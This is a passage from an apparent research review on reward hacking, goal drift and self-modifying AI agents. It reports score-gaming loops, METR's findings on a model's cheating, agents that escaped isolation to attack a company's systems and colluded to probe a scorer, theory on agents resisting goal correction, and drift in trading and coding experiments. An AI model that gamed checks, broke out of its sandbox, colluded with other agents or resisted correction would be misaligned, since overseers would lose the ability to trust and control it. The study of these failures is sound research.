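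It is more cautious to read the gap as an upper limit on gaming than to treat any positive gap as reward hacking, as Zhao and colleagues do, because combined features are harder to build than single ones, and probably more so in a large program. Their follow-up test supports this. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent there had lacked a reason to make the features work together. The C compiler's gap grew by 25 points and several other tasks hardly changed, which suggests that those agents couldn't do the work even when it would have raised their score.

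### More steps, more false gains

The appendix of *SpecBench* reprints an earlier study by the same group of loops that improve code by repeated selection. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each had 100 steps to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The loop had access to the kernel's speed when it ran on its own. A hidden evaluation then measured whether the kernel sped up the training of a whole model.

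In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations, the visible speed improved but the hidden result didn't. The same happened in 46.8% of a second set of tasks, such as scheduling and packing problems, where the agent saw only some of the test cases. On the kernels, the gap between visible and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. This fits the idea that a search runs out of real improvements early and then finds more and more edits that raise only the visible score.

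The rates probably overstate gaming here too. If a kernel accounts for 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1% overall, which measurement noise could easily hide. A real improvement would then count as a hack. The exploits that Zhao and colleagues describe, such as switching off a calculation that training needs, are more serious, but the rates count them together with real improvements too small to detect.

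They also had the model review its edits for signs of gaming after every improvement. This reduced the rate of gaming from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels but increased it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the other tasks. If the false gains came mainly from agents that hadn't thought about the purpose of the task, the reminder should have helped on both sets of tasks. It may have failed to do so because the score still rewarded the same edits after the review.

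### When the model supplies the exploits

Selection can keep an exploit only if some candidate contains one, so it matters how often a model produces exploits unprompted. This question came up in June 2026 when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

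The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

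METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. An improvement loop that scored changes only on whether tasks passed would be using the highest estimate, and would give the cheating attempts the top score.

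METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR believes that such rates also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR states that its conclusions didn't change as a result.

No loop had selected these attempts during the test. The model already had the tendency, and would still have it in an improvement loop. A model like this one might produce exploits much more often than the once in a hundred attempts used in the table of candidates above, and then even a short search would be likely to find one.

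### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

A month later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Three outside investigators examined their messages and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

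METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had, by mistake, received tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. They had already found another way to produce the required answers, but their reading of a paper about the test led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the answers they had.

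METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail and found these two motives hard to tell apart, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the percentages.

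Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to make their cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer. The same methods could also have misled a person reading the records, so the narrower motive is only partly reassuring.

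### Why gaming is not yet a change of goal

Goal drift requires a goal to change over time. In the hallucination run, the scoring rule and the model's weights stayed the same for all 150 iterations. The agent that removed the markers raised its score by changing its code, as related agents did more honestly, but the checker couldn't distinguish its edit from a real fix. Likewise, Codex wrote both the real compiler and the lookup table in the same search, under the same instruction, and it would be odd to say that its goal changed in between.

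*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation, in which a deployed agent pursues goals that conflict with those its training objective encoded. Such an agent may score badly on the proxy too.

Closing the loophole could help distinguish gaming from goal drift. Suppose Zhang and colleagues had moved the markers into code the agent couldn't edit and let its descendants continue. If the descendants went back to working on the invented tool calls, or looked for another way to get around the checker, the score would still explain their behavior. If they kept making changes that no longer raised the score, and those changes consistently served some other end, goal drift would become a serious possibility. None of the studies described here reports a test like this.

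Someone who takes the instruction as the goal can reasonably object that gaming the score is a lasting departure from it. The agent was told to stop inventing tool calls and to leave the markers alone, and later versions built on the gamed one would follow neither instruction. If attributing a goal to a system is justified by how well it predicts the system's behavior, as Arike and colleagues accept, then "raise the score" is a better description of the later versions' goal than "cure the fault".

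The goal "raise the score" predicted the earlier versions just as well. Pursuing the score and pursuing the cure led to the same edits until the loophole appeared, so the evidence fits an agent that had followed the score from the start. This argument is sound, but if everything that raises the score counts as the old goal, drift inside a scored loop becomes almost impossible to observe, however far the result moves from what the person asked for.

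The Hugging Face incident is the strongest case for the objection, but it doesn't establish goal drift. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In the first hours, most of the agents' messages were about producing valid solutions, and by 10 July the majority were about tricking the scorer. But an agent has drifted only if it could still pursue the original goal, and many of these agents couldn't. New agents also kept joining, so a change in the messages as a whole doesn't show that any particular agent had changed.

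METR found that some agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for others, which is harder to explain. One still had a very large budget left and hesitated, but eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and METR noticed no attempts to leave the work to others. Nobody had told the agents to help one another, and gaming their own scores can't explain why they did.

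Even so, several of the agents that gave up their runs believed they had already been disqualified, so in their view they were giving up little. And a tendency to help other agents isn't drift if the model already had it from training. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen or whether it was part of a wider pattern. A follow-up experiment could give fresh copies of the model a solvable task, some with the other agents' messages and some without. The copies that had seen the messages could then start a new task without them. If they still put the group ahead of their assigned task and the other copies didn't, that would be much better evidence of a changed goal than anything in the published record of the incident.

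## What theory says about self-modifying agents keeping their goals

The agents that gamed their scores may well have kept the same goal throughout. This would fit an argument, older than language-model agents, that an agent that changes its own goal will usually do worse by the original one.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro popularized the argument that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals from change. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

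An agent chooses actions, including changes to its own goal, by how well they serve its present goal. A version of the agent with a different goal would usually do less for the present one, so the agent usually has reason to avoid the change. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to win chess games. It would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

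The argument applies to any goal, good or bad. If the volunteer's agent has taken "improve this app" to mean "make its pages faster", it has as much reason to protect that meaning as a better-informed agent would have to protect the meaning she intended.

Omohundro listed three exceptions in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goal. It might adopt a wish to retaliate, and show it to others, to deter attacks. Or it might delete parts of its goal that it doesn't expect to use, if they take up a lot of storage. He thought this last case unlikely, but it is more plausible for an agent whose goals are in its prompt. Every line of a prompt costs money and takes up room that the model could use for the task, so a rule about simultaneous bookings that hasn't mattered for fifty rounds is an obvious one to cut.

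### Three ways to judge a change of goal

The argument assumes that the agent foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its current goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens when either assumption fails.

In their model, each action both affects the world and sets the goal or the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will have at the next step. The goal is a utility function $u$, which gives every step a value between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent can make any change to itself at any time.

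Three kinds of agent calculate the value of an action at time $t$ differently:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

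Here $h_k$ is what has happened in the world up to step $k$, $u_t$ is the agent's present goal, and $u_{k+1}$ is its goal after step $k$. The label "same" marks a forecast in which the present policy keeps choosing the actions, however the agent has modified itself, and "changed" marks one in which the modified agent chooses them.

Suppose goal A is correct bookings and goal B is fast pages. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. If the agent keeps A, the future is worth 90 by A. If it switches to B, the future is worth 100 by B because the pages are very fast, but only 40 by A because the hall is sometimes double-booked.

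| Agent | Goal that judges the future | Policy it expects to act later | Value of keeping A | Value of switching to B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future goal | Either | 90 | 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Present goal | Present policy | 90 | 90 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present goal | Modified policy | 90 | 40 | Keeps A |

The hedonistic agent can plan to adopt B, work for B and then score the result by B, so it switches. The ignorant agent cares only about A but doesn't realise that switching would change its later actions. It expects 90 either way, so chance can decide whether it switches. If it does, it gets 40. Only the realistic agent recognises that keeping A yields 90 and switching yields 40.

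Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, the best change is to a goal that gives the highest value to everything. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently, after which it has no reason to play well. An ignorant agent may or may not change itself, since it sees no difference between the two. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original goal. It may still change its code, for example to run faster, but not in a way that makes it do worse by that goal.

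Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its goal if it changes itself only for a strict gain. That rule would also keep the ignorant agent from changing its goal, since going from 90 to 90 is not a gain. But an agent given an open instruction such as "improve this" has been told to make a change, so it has a reason to hand over the new version even if it sees no difference between the two.

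### What a stable goal doesn't prevent

The theorem for realistic agents covers changes to the goal, but not to the information the agent uses to judge its success. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report high rewards without any wins. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent that stopped writing log markers did something similar.

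A realistic agent also has a reason to resist correction. If its designers discover that they specified the goal badly and try to fix it, the agent will judge the fix by the bad goal. If they meant it to refine its goal as it learns, it may have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Under an open instruction, this could make the agent's first guess at the goal permanent. The volunteer would probably prefer an agent whose idea of "better" can still change when she explains what she wants.

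### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design, has a stricter condition for changing itself. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with a program for dealing with the outside world, which can be quite poor, and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the environment as far as anyone knows it, and the utility function. The machine tries out possible rewrites and carries one out only when it has proved that

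$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The option to keep searching includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than both waiting and keeping the current code. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

The machine may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher and the utility function. It can replace the utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one, so in the example above it would keep A.

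This protection covers only what the utility function contains. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, if repeating one simple action forever earns the highest reward. If the volunteer's utility function included bookings and speed but not the privacy of members' phone numbers, the machine would have no reason to keep the code that hides those numbers. It could lose that safety behaviour without any change to the goal she wrote.

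The machine must also ignore every change it can't prove is an improvement, however good, and in some environments it would never find a proof. Nobody could write the axioms for the village hall app, because "Improve this app" doesn't define a utility function and the volunteer can't describe mathematically how people will use the booking page.

### Trusting a successor

Even with suitable axioms, proof-based agents have a problem when they hand over to successors of the same kind. An agent "tiles" if it creates such a successor, which creates another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* is about how the first agent can trust that the later ones will keep similar goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question in 2013, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares returned to it in 2015.

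Suppose the volunteer's agent wants to replace itself with a faster version that deletes code only after proving that bookings will stay correct. The old agent can't check every deletion in advance, because the faster version is useful for finding changes the old one would miss. So the old agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same axioms $T$, then the old agent has to prove, for every statement $\varphi$, "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true".

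Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gets in the way. Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", it states that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

So $T$ can prove the guarantee for $\varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$. If $T$ proved the guarantee for every statement, it would also prove every statement, including "0 = 1", and its proofs would be worthless. On LessWrong, this failure of trust is known as the Löbian obstacle. The old agent could still trust a successor that used weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

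The obstacle doesn't predict goal drift. An agent that insisted on a proof would reject harmless replacements and stay as it was. If it accepted good test results instead, it could keep improving, but it would be confident in its successor only about the behavior the tests covered.

### When small errors grow

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but allow small errors. In the most worrying case, the agent's choices can fall short of the best ones by up to $\varepsilon$ in total discounted value.

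The problem comes from discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, losing all 100 points of value at step 460 costs less than one point as seen from step 1. If the agent's choices can be off by one point, it may turn itself into a version that will be useless by step 460. In general, the expected loss at step $t$ can be as high as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

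For $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 2.7 points at step 100, 7.4 at step 200, 20 at step 300 and 55 at step 400. The loss comes sooner with heavier discounting. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the error is again 1% of the highest possible total, the agent can lose everything by step 45. An agent that has the same error limit but can't modify itself keeps its loss within $\varepsilon$ at every step.

This matters only to someone who gives the distant future more weight than the agent's calculations do. Tětek and colleagues think that would often be the case, because designers may use discounting only to make planning feasible. The volunteer, for example, doesn't think a double booking next year matters less than one tomorrow.

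Errors of knowledge, by contrast, don't make an agent worse over time. An agent that optimises perfectly, but with a slightly wrong goal, belief or discount factor, never makes a change that looks bad given its nearly correct knowledge. This is reassuring about drift, but the constant loss can still be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent with an error of 0.01 in the utility of each step can lose up to 2 points out of 100. For an error of 0.01 in the agent's predictions, the upper bound on the loss is 99.5 points. Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is at most twice the true worst case, so an agent with slightly wrong beliefs could lose about half of the available value from the start.

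All of these figures describe worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can change itself without limit and that nobody can correct it. The second assumption doesn't hold when a volunteer looks at the app every morning, though she will notice only visible damage.

### How well a language-model agent fits

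A realistic agent can assign its options numerical values, such as 90 and 40, but a language-model agent has trained dispositions and some text instructions. The instruction "improve this app" doesn't specify how many double bookings a faster page is worth. If the agent's current goal is unclear, it can't tell whether a change would serve that goal badly.

Omohundro expected agents with implicit goals to make them explicit as a guide for future versions. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents that could edit their own value statements turned them into something closer to notes on the polygon task. This looks like a failed prediction if the value statement was the agent's goal. But if the goal was the polygon score, the statement was only a means to it, and the theory predicts that the agent would rewrite it to raise the score. Because the theory takes the goal as given, we can't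 use it to choose between these readings.

A goal held in text is also easy to change by accident. An agent that shortens its instruction file without considering how the next version will read it behaves like the ignorant agent. The next version starts from the new text without a record of the old one, so any goal it protects is the altered one.

There is some evidence that accidental text can persist through self-modification. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with hyperagents, which can rewrite their own improvement procedure. The benchmark included tasks with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for, so the part of the system that makes the edits added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote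 insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. This looks like safety erosion rather than goal drift, since the agents were still trying to solve their tasks, but a stray change to a goal could persist in the same way.

The theorem for realistic agents also requires good foresight. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, almost half of the new agents could no longer edit code. An agent that had foreseen this would not have made the changes that produced them. The results on imperfect agents are therefore more relevant, but they depend on $\varepsilon$, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for an agent without a utility function.

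In most improvement loops, a score determines which changes are kept. Suppose every version proposes only changes that it believes will serve goal A, but the score rewards goal B. Some of those beliefs will be wrong, and the loop will keep the mistakes that happen to serve B. After enough rounds, later versions could serve B even though no version chose to give up A. Something like this happened in the *Self-Taught Optimizer* experiments, where "simplified" versions without the limits on model calls scored better and survived. The theorems can't rule out this kind of drift, because they concern what an agent chooses for itself.

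One could instead treat the whole loop as the agent, with the score as its utility function. The score then stays fixed, as the theory predicts, but the loop is short-sighted because a benchmark measures only how well the present version does its tasks. A Gödel machine would count a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark performance and its potential for further self-improvement.

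### What the theorems predict, and for whom

The theorems support the prediction that an agent won't knowingly give up its goal if the goal is clear, the agent foresees the effects of a change, and it decides for itself whether to make that change. Such an agent should also resist other people's attempts to change its goal. If an agent does abandon its goal, at least one of these conditions has failed.

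An experiment could help show whether a coding agent behaves like the ignorant, hedonistic or realistic agent. Researchers would give it an editable file that sets goal A and suggest an edit that in effect replaces A with B. In half of the runs, they would say nothing about the consequences. In the other half, they would say that the edited version would score 40 on A and 100 on B. An agent that accepted the edit only when it wasn't told the consequences would be acting like the ignorant agent. One that accepted the edit after seeing the scores, and cited the 100 as its reason, would look hedonistic. Refusing in both cases would fit the realistic agent, but a model might also refuse because it had learned in training to leave instruction files alone.

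Such an experiment would still miss drift that occurs as a conversation grows longer. A language model's behaviour can shift this way even when no file or weight changes. In the theorists' models, a goal changes only when the agent takes an action that changes it, and the theorems don't predict whether this kind of shift will happen.

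## Whether agents' goals move in long runs

Researchers have directly measured goal drift within a long conversation, first in a trading game and later in coding tasks. They have tracked alignment across successive self-modifications much less often, and usually by measuring something other than the agent's goal.

### A trading game with two goals

The trading simulation by Arike and colleagues compares an agent that faces a competing goal with a baseline agent that doesn't. The agent manages a fund and trades shares once a quarter. Its system prompt sets one of two goals, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and the simulation is designed so that the agent can't serve both.

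The experiments introduce the competing goal in two ways. In some runs, the agent receives news articles and emails in favor of it, such as a complaint from a pension fund about poor returns. None of these messages contains an order to change goals, but once the agent starts to move toward the competing goal, it receives further articles praising the new direction. In other runs, the system prompt instructs the agent to pursue the competing goal first and switch back once the fund reaches a certain size.

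There is one score for what the agent does and another for what it fails to undo:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available money the agent puts into investments that fit its goal, and $\psi$ is the share of the final portfolio that still fits the other goal. The subscript $b$ marks the baseline run, and $e$ marks the test run.

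Suppose an agent must cut emissions after a period of pursuing profit. In the baseline run, it puts 90% of its money into low-emission shares and ends with 5% of its portfolio in high-emission shares. In the test run, it also puts 90% into low-emission shares but keeps the high-emission shares it bought earlier, which make up 45% of the final portfolio. Its score is 0 for actions and 0.40 for inaction.

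All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. After 30 quarters, the drift scores for actions ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

With the stronger prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), which is the study's best-known result. The same model scored above 0.9 when given the plain prompt and a profit goal, which was worse than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. An open instruction is weaker than even the plain prompt because it doesn't name a goal.

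Most models were worse at switching back after a temporary goal than at resisting emails. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters under the temporary goal, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its actions in 240 runs, some with a temporary phase of 64 quarters. It was slightly slow to sell old shares in the hardest runs. Across models, failing to sell was more common than buying the wrong thing.

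Arike and colleagues also asked the agents to state their goal at the end of the runs that combined a temporary goal with pressure. GPT-4o mini named a goal that conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers strengthen the evidence for drift, because careless trading wouldn't explain why an agent also describes its goal differently. But the agent produced those answers from the same long prompt as its trades, so they don't show that the change would outlast the session.

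### Copying what is already in the history

Three further tests were designed to find the cause of the drift. In the first, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the instruction and the later decisions explains little of the drift.

The second test kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. An agent that merely continued the pattern would produce more nonsense, fail to trade and receive the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, especially in the models that had drifted most in the original runs. But most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result "only suggestive evidence" that agents copy their own earlier behavior.

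In the third test, the models continued each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude drifted through its actions for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the differences were again not significant, and a large gap between the two models remained in both cases.

If copying is the main cause, an agent's past behaviour matters more than the length of the run. In the village hall case, an agent that could see its twenty earlier rounds of removing slow tests would have twenty examples to copy in round twenty-one, even if the volunteer had since asked for something else.

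### Newer models and a weaker agent's history

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025 and a more explicit prompt. They scored the portfolio at each step as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in shares that fit the goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in shares that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. The portfolio with 45% in oil shares would score 0.45 if the rest were in low-emission shares. An agent that invested nothing would score 0.5, the same as one that split its money evenly, so a middling score doesn't always mean a divided loyalty.

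Under pressure alone, the newer models kept to their goal for all 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. The system prompt still stated the original goal, and the new model had ten quarters to return to it. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

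| Test | Models that kept or recovered the goal consistently |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure | All the newer models, apart from brief fluctuations |
| Takeover of a run that had drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini |
| Takeover after a failed switch back from a 16-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking |
| Takeover after a failed switch back from a 32-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |

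Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking failed to recover from the drift under pressure and generally added to it. All the takeovers in this test used the same GPT-4o mini run, with ten repeats per model, so a different run's history might have given different results.

The simulation praises an agent once it drifts, so the new model inherited both another agent's bad decisions and messages from people who seemed pleased with them. In one run, Qwen3-235B cited the fund's "positive recognition" while it continued the low-emission strategy. It may have copied the pattern or concluded that the fund now wanted this, and the experiment doesn't show which.

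After the longer temporary goal, most models named the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept the shares they already held. In a similar run of its own, Qwen3-235B called its old holdings "prime candidates for sale" and then kept them because it had no "explicit sell orders". Keeping old shares can produce a very high drift score. If the history contains 42 quarters of low-emission purchases and the new model puts the next ten budgets into profitable shares, then with equal budgets and steady prices, 42/52 of the portfolio still fits the wrong goal. The drift score is 0.81, although every new purchase was correct. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required agents to use all their money for the current goal, but the agents seem to have partly carried out that goal rather than adopted a new one.

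Unclear wording also contributed. The stronger prompt included a sentence saying that money tied up in old shares was part of the budget. GPT-5 mini consistently recovered from the inherited drift when the prompt included that sentence, but struggled to do so when it was removed.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal after the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters. They rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without drawing attention to the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when thinking was enabled, writing in one run that it had been "doing the complete opposite of my mandate". Without thinking, it consistently kept pursuing the old goal, as did Qwen3-235B. This is inertia rather than drift, because the agent keeps doing what it was originally told. It would still matter to a volunteer who corrects her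 instruction halfway through a run and assumes that the agent is following the new version.

A simple test of obedience to the system prompt didn't predict any of these results well. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B, which had readily adopted inherited drift, followed it the next most often. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they had been reliable when the system prompt changed.

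### When the drift runs towards safety

In a second setting, Menon and colleagues had agents manage the queue in a hospital emergency department. The assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Reports of deaths and complaints put pressure on the agents to drift towards treating the sickest first. Most newer models drifted little, and most returned to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. A low drift score here means that the agent kept uninsured patients waiting while some of them died, so the score measures how closely the agent followed the instruction, not whether the instruction was good.

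The same problem arises in software. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an instruction file containing a rule that favoured one value over another, then twelve programming tasks in random order. In half of the experiments, the code included comments against following the rule, ranging from a colleague's tip to a notice about an external audit. A program then checked each piece of finished code for a violation. The team ran each combination of model, rule and pressure from comments ten times.

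| Rule in the instruction file | Under pressure to break it | Opposite rule, under pressure to break that |
|---|---|---|
| Send user records to the data system without anonymising them (utility over privacy) | GPT-5 mini went from no violations to nearly all; Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly | Grok Code Fast 1 gave up the privacy rule; the others hardly ever did |
| Write service passwords into the source code (convenience over security) | Violations rose over time for GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 | Little drift |
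| Reuse a stored login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations (efficiency over security) | GPT-5 mini reached 100% violations by the ninth task; few from the others | Little drift |

Most of this drift went towards privacy and security. Saebo and colleagues attribute this to values that models acquire in training, which made the agents quicker to abandon a rule that conflicted with those values than one that agreed with them. Two results from the trading game fit this explanation. Agents drifted further from profit towards low emissions than the other way round, and messages worked better if they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest. Arike and colleagues caution that differences between the two sets of messages could also explain the first result.

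The resulting software may well be safer than what the instruction asked for. Passwords in source code are a well-known risk, and a payment service has good reason to check a login again. But the agent can't always tell whether its change is an improvement. In the privacy experiment, according to the instruction, an authorised agreement covered the raw records, and other systems needed them in that form. If the volunteer had asked to keep the committee's shared password in the code so that anyone could run the app, and the agent had removed it overnight, the committee might have been locked out.

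It is also unclear whether an agent that obeys such a comment has changed its goal. The most severe comments were notices that the legal department had banned what the instruction required. A human developer who found such a notice would probably stop and ask, and an agent that complies may believe that its employer's wishes have changed. The danger is that anyone who can edit the code can write one. Grok Code Fast 1 also stopped protecting privacy in response to arguments in comments, and it told the user that it was exporting records "without anonymization".

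The paper lists accumulated context as a cause of drift alongside values and pressure, but the evidence for context alone is weak. An agent on its ninth task has also read more hostile comments than an agent on its first, and without those comments violations stayed rare in most experiments. The results therefore fit repeated persuasion better than an effect of time. Violations did rise without the comments for GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 under the password rule, but that check counted any code without one of the listed passwords as a violation, so it would also count an unfinished feature. When a language model reviewed the same runs for deliberate violations, it didn't confirm the rise.

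### Measuring alignment from one update to the next

Drift within a conversation doesn't reveal what happens when each version of an agent produces the next. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, set out to measure this with a Goal Drift Index. They gave the model Qwen3-8B 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering, with up to 20 improvement cycles per task. The index compares the current answer with the first one:

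$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is a distance between texts or groups of texts, and a value above 0.44 stops the process. The researchers fitted the weights to a small set of answers in which people had marked substantial drift. The index averaged 0.32 for code, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness. The answers broke none of the set rules in code or mathematics, but the truthfulness tasks had 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

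Despite its name, the index measures how much the text changes, which may have nothing to do with the goal. Suppose a model fixes a broken program by rewriting it, with a structural distance of 1, a vocabulary distance of 0.7, and distances for meaning and distribution of 0.2 and 0.3. The index is then 0.46, high enough to stop the process even though the new program works. Deleting one of forty tests would barely change the index, even if the deletion reflected a change in the goal.

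The result is also limited evidence about self-modification, because each cycle only prompts the model to improve its answer and leaves the agent itself unchanged. Every run had the safeguards switched on, so there is no run without them for comparison. The typical run length is unclear too, because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged before the limit as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

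Other studies change something more lasting but measure safety instead of goals.

| Study | What changes | Length | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | The answer to a task | Up to 20 cycles | Difference from the first answer, and broken rules |
| *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) | The model's weights | 500 training steps | Refusals of harmful requests |
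| *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) | The experience an agent learns from | Up to 800 steps | Unsafe behaviour in web and simulated physical tasks |
| Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench* | Instruction files, memory procedures or skills | Five tasks | Safety in five later tasks |

These lengths aren't comparable, since a training step is a small adjustment to the weights and a task can involve many edits. The longer studies do show how the decline progresses. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, three models began by refusing 96% to 99% of harmful requests. They lost 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at around 70% to 75%. This loss was gradual, like the one Shao and colleagues saw in self-trained models. The paper predicts further collapse with longer training, but its curves level off, which suggests a slower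 loss.

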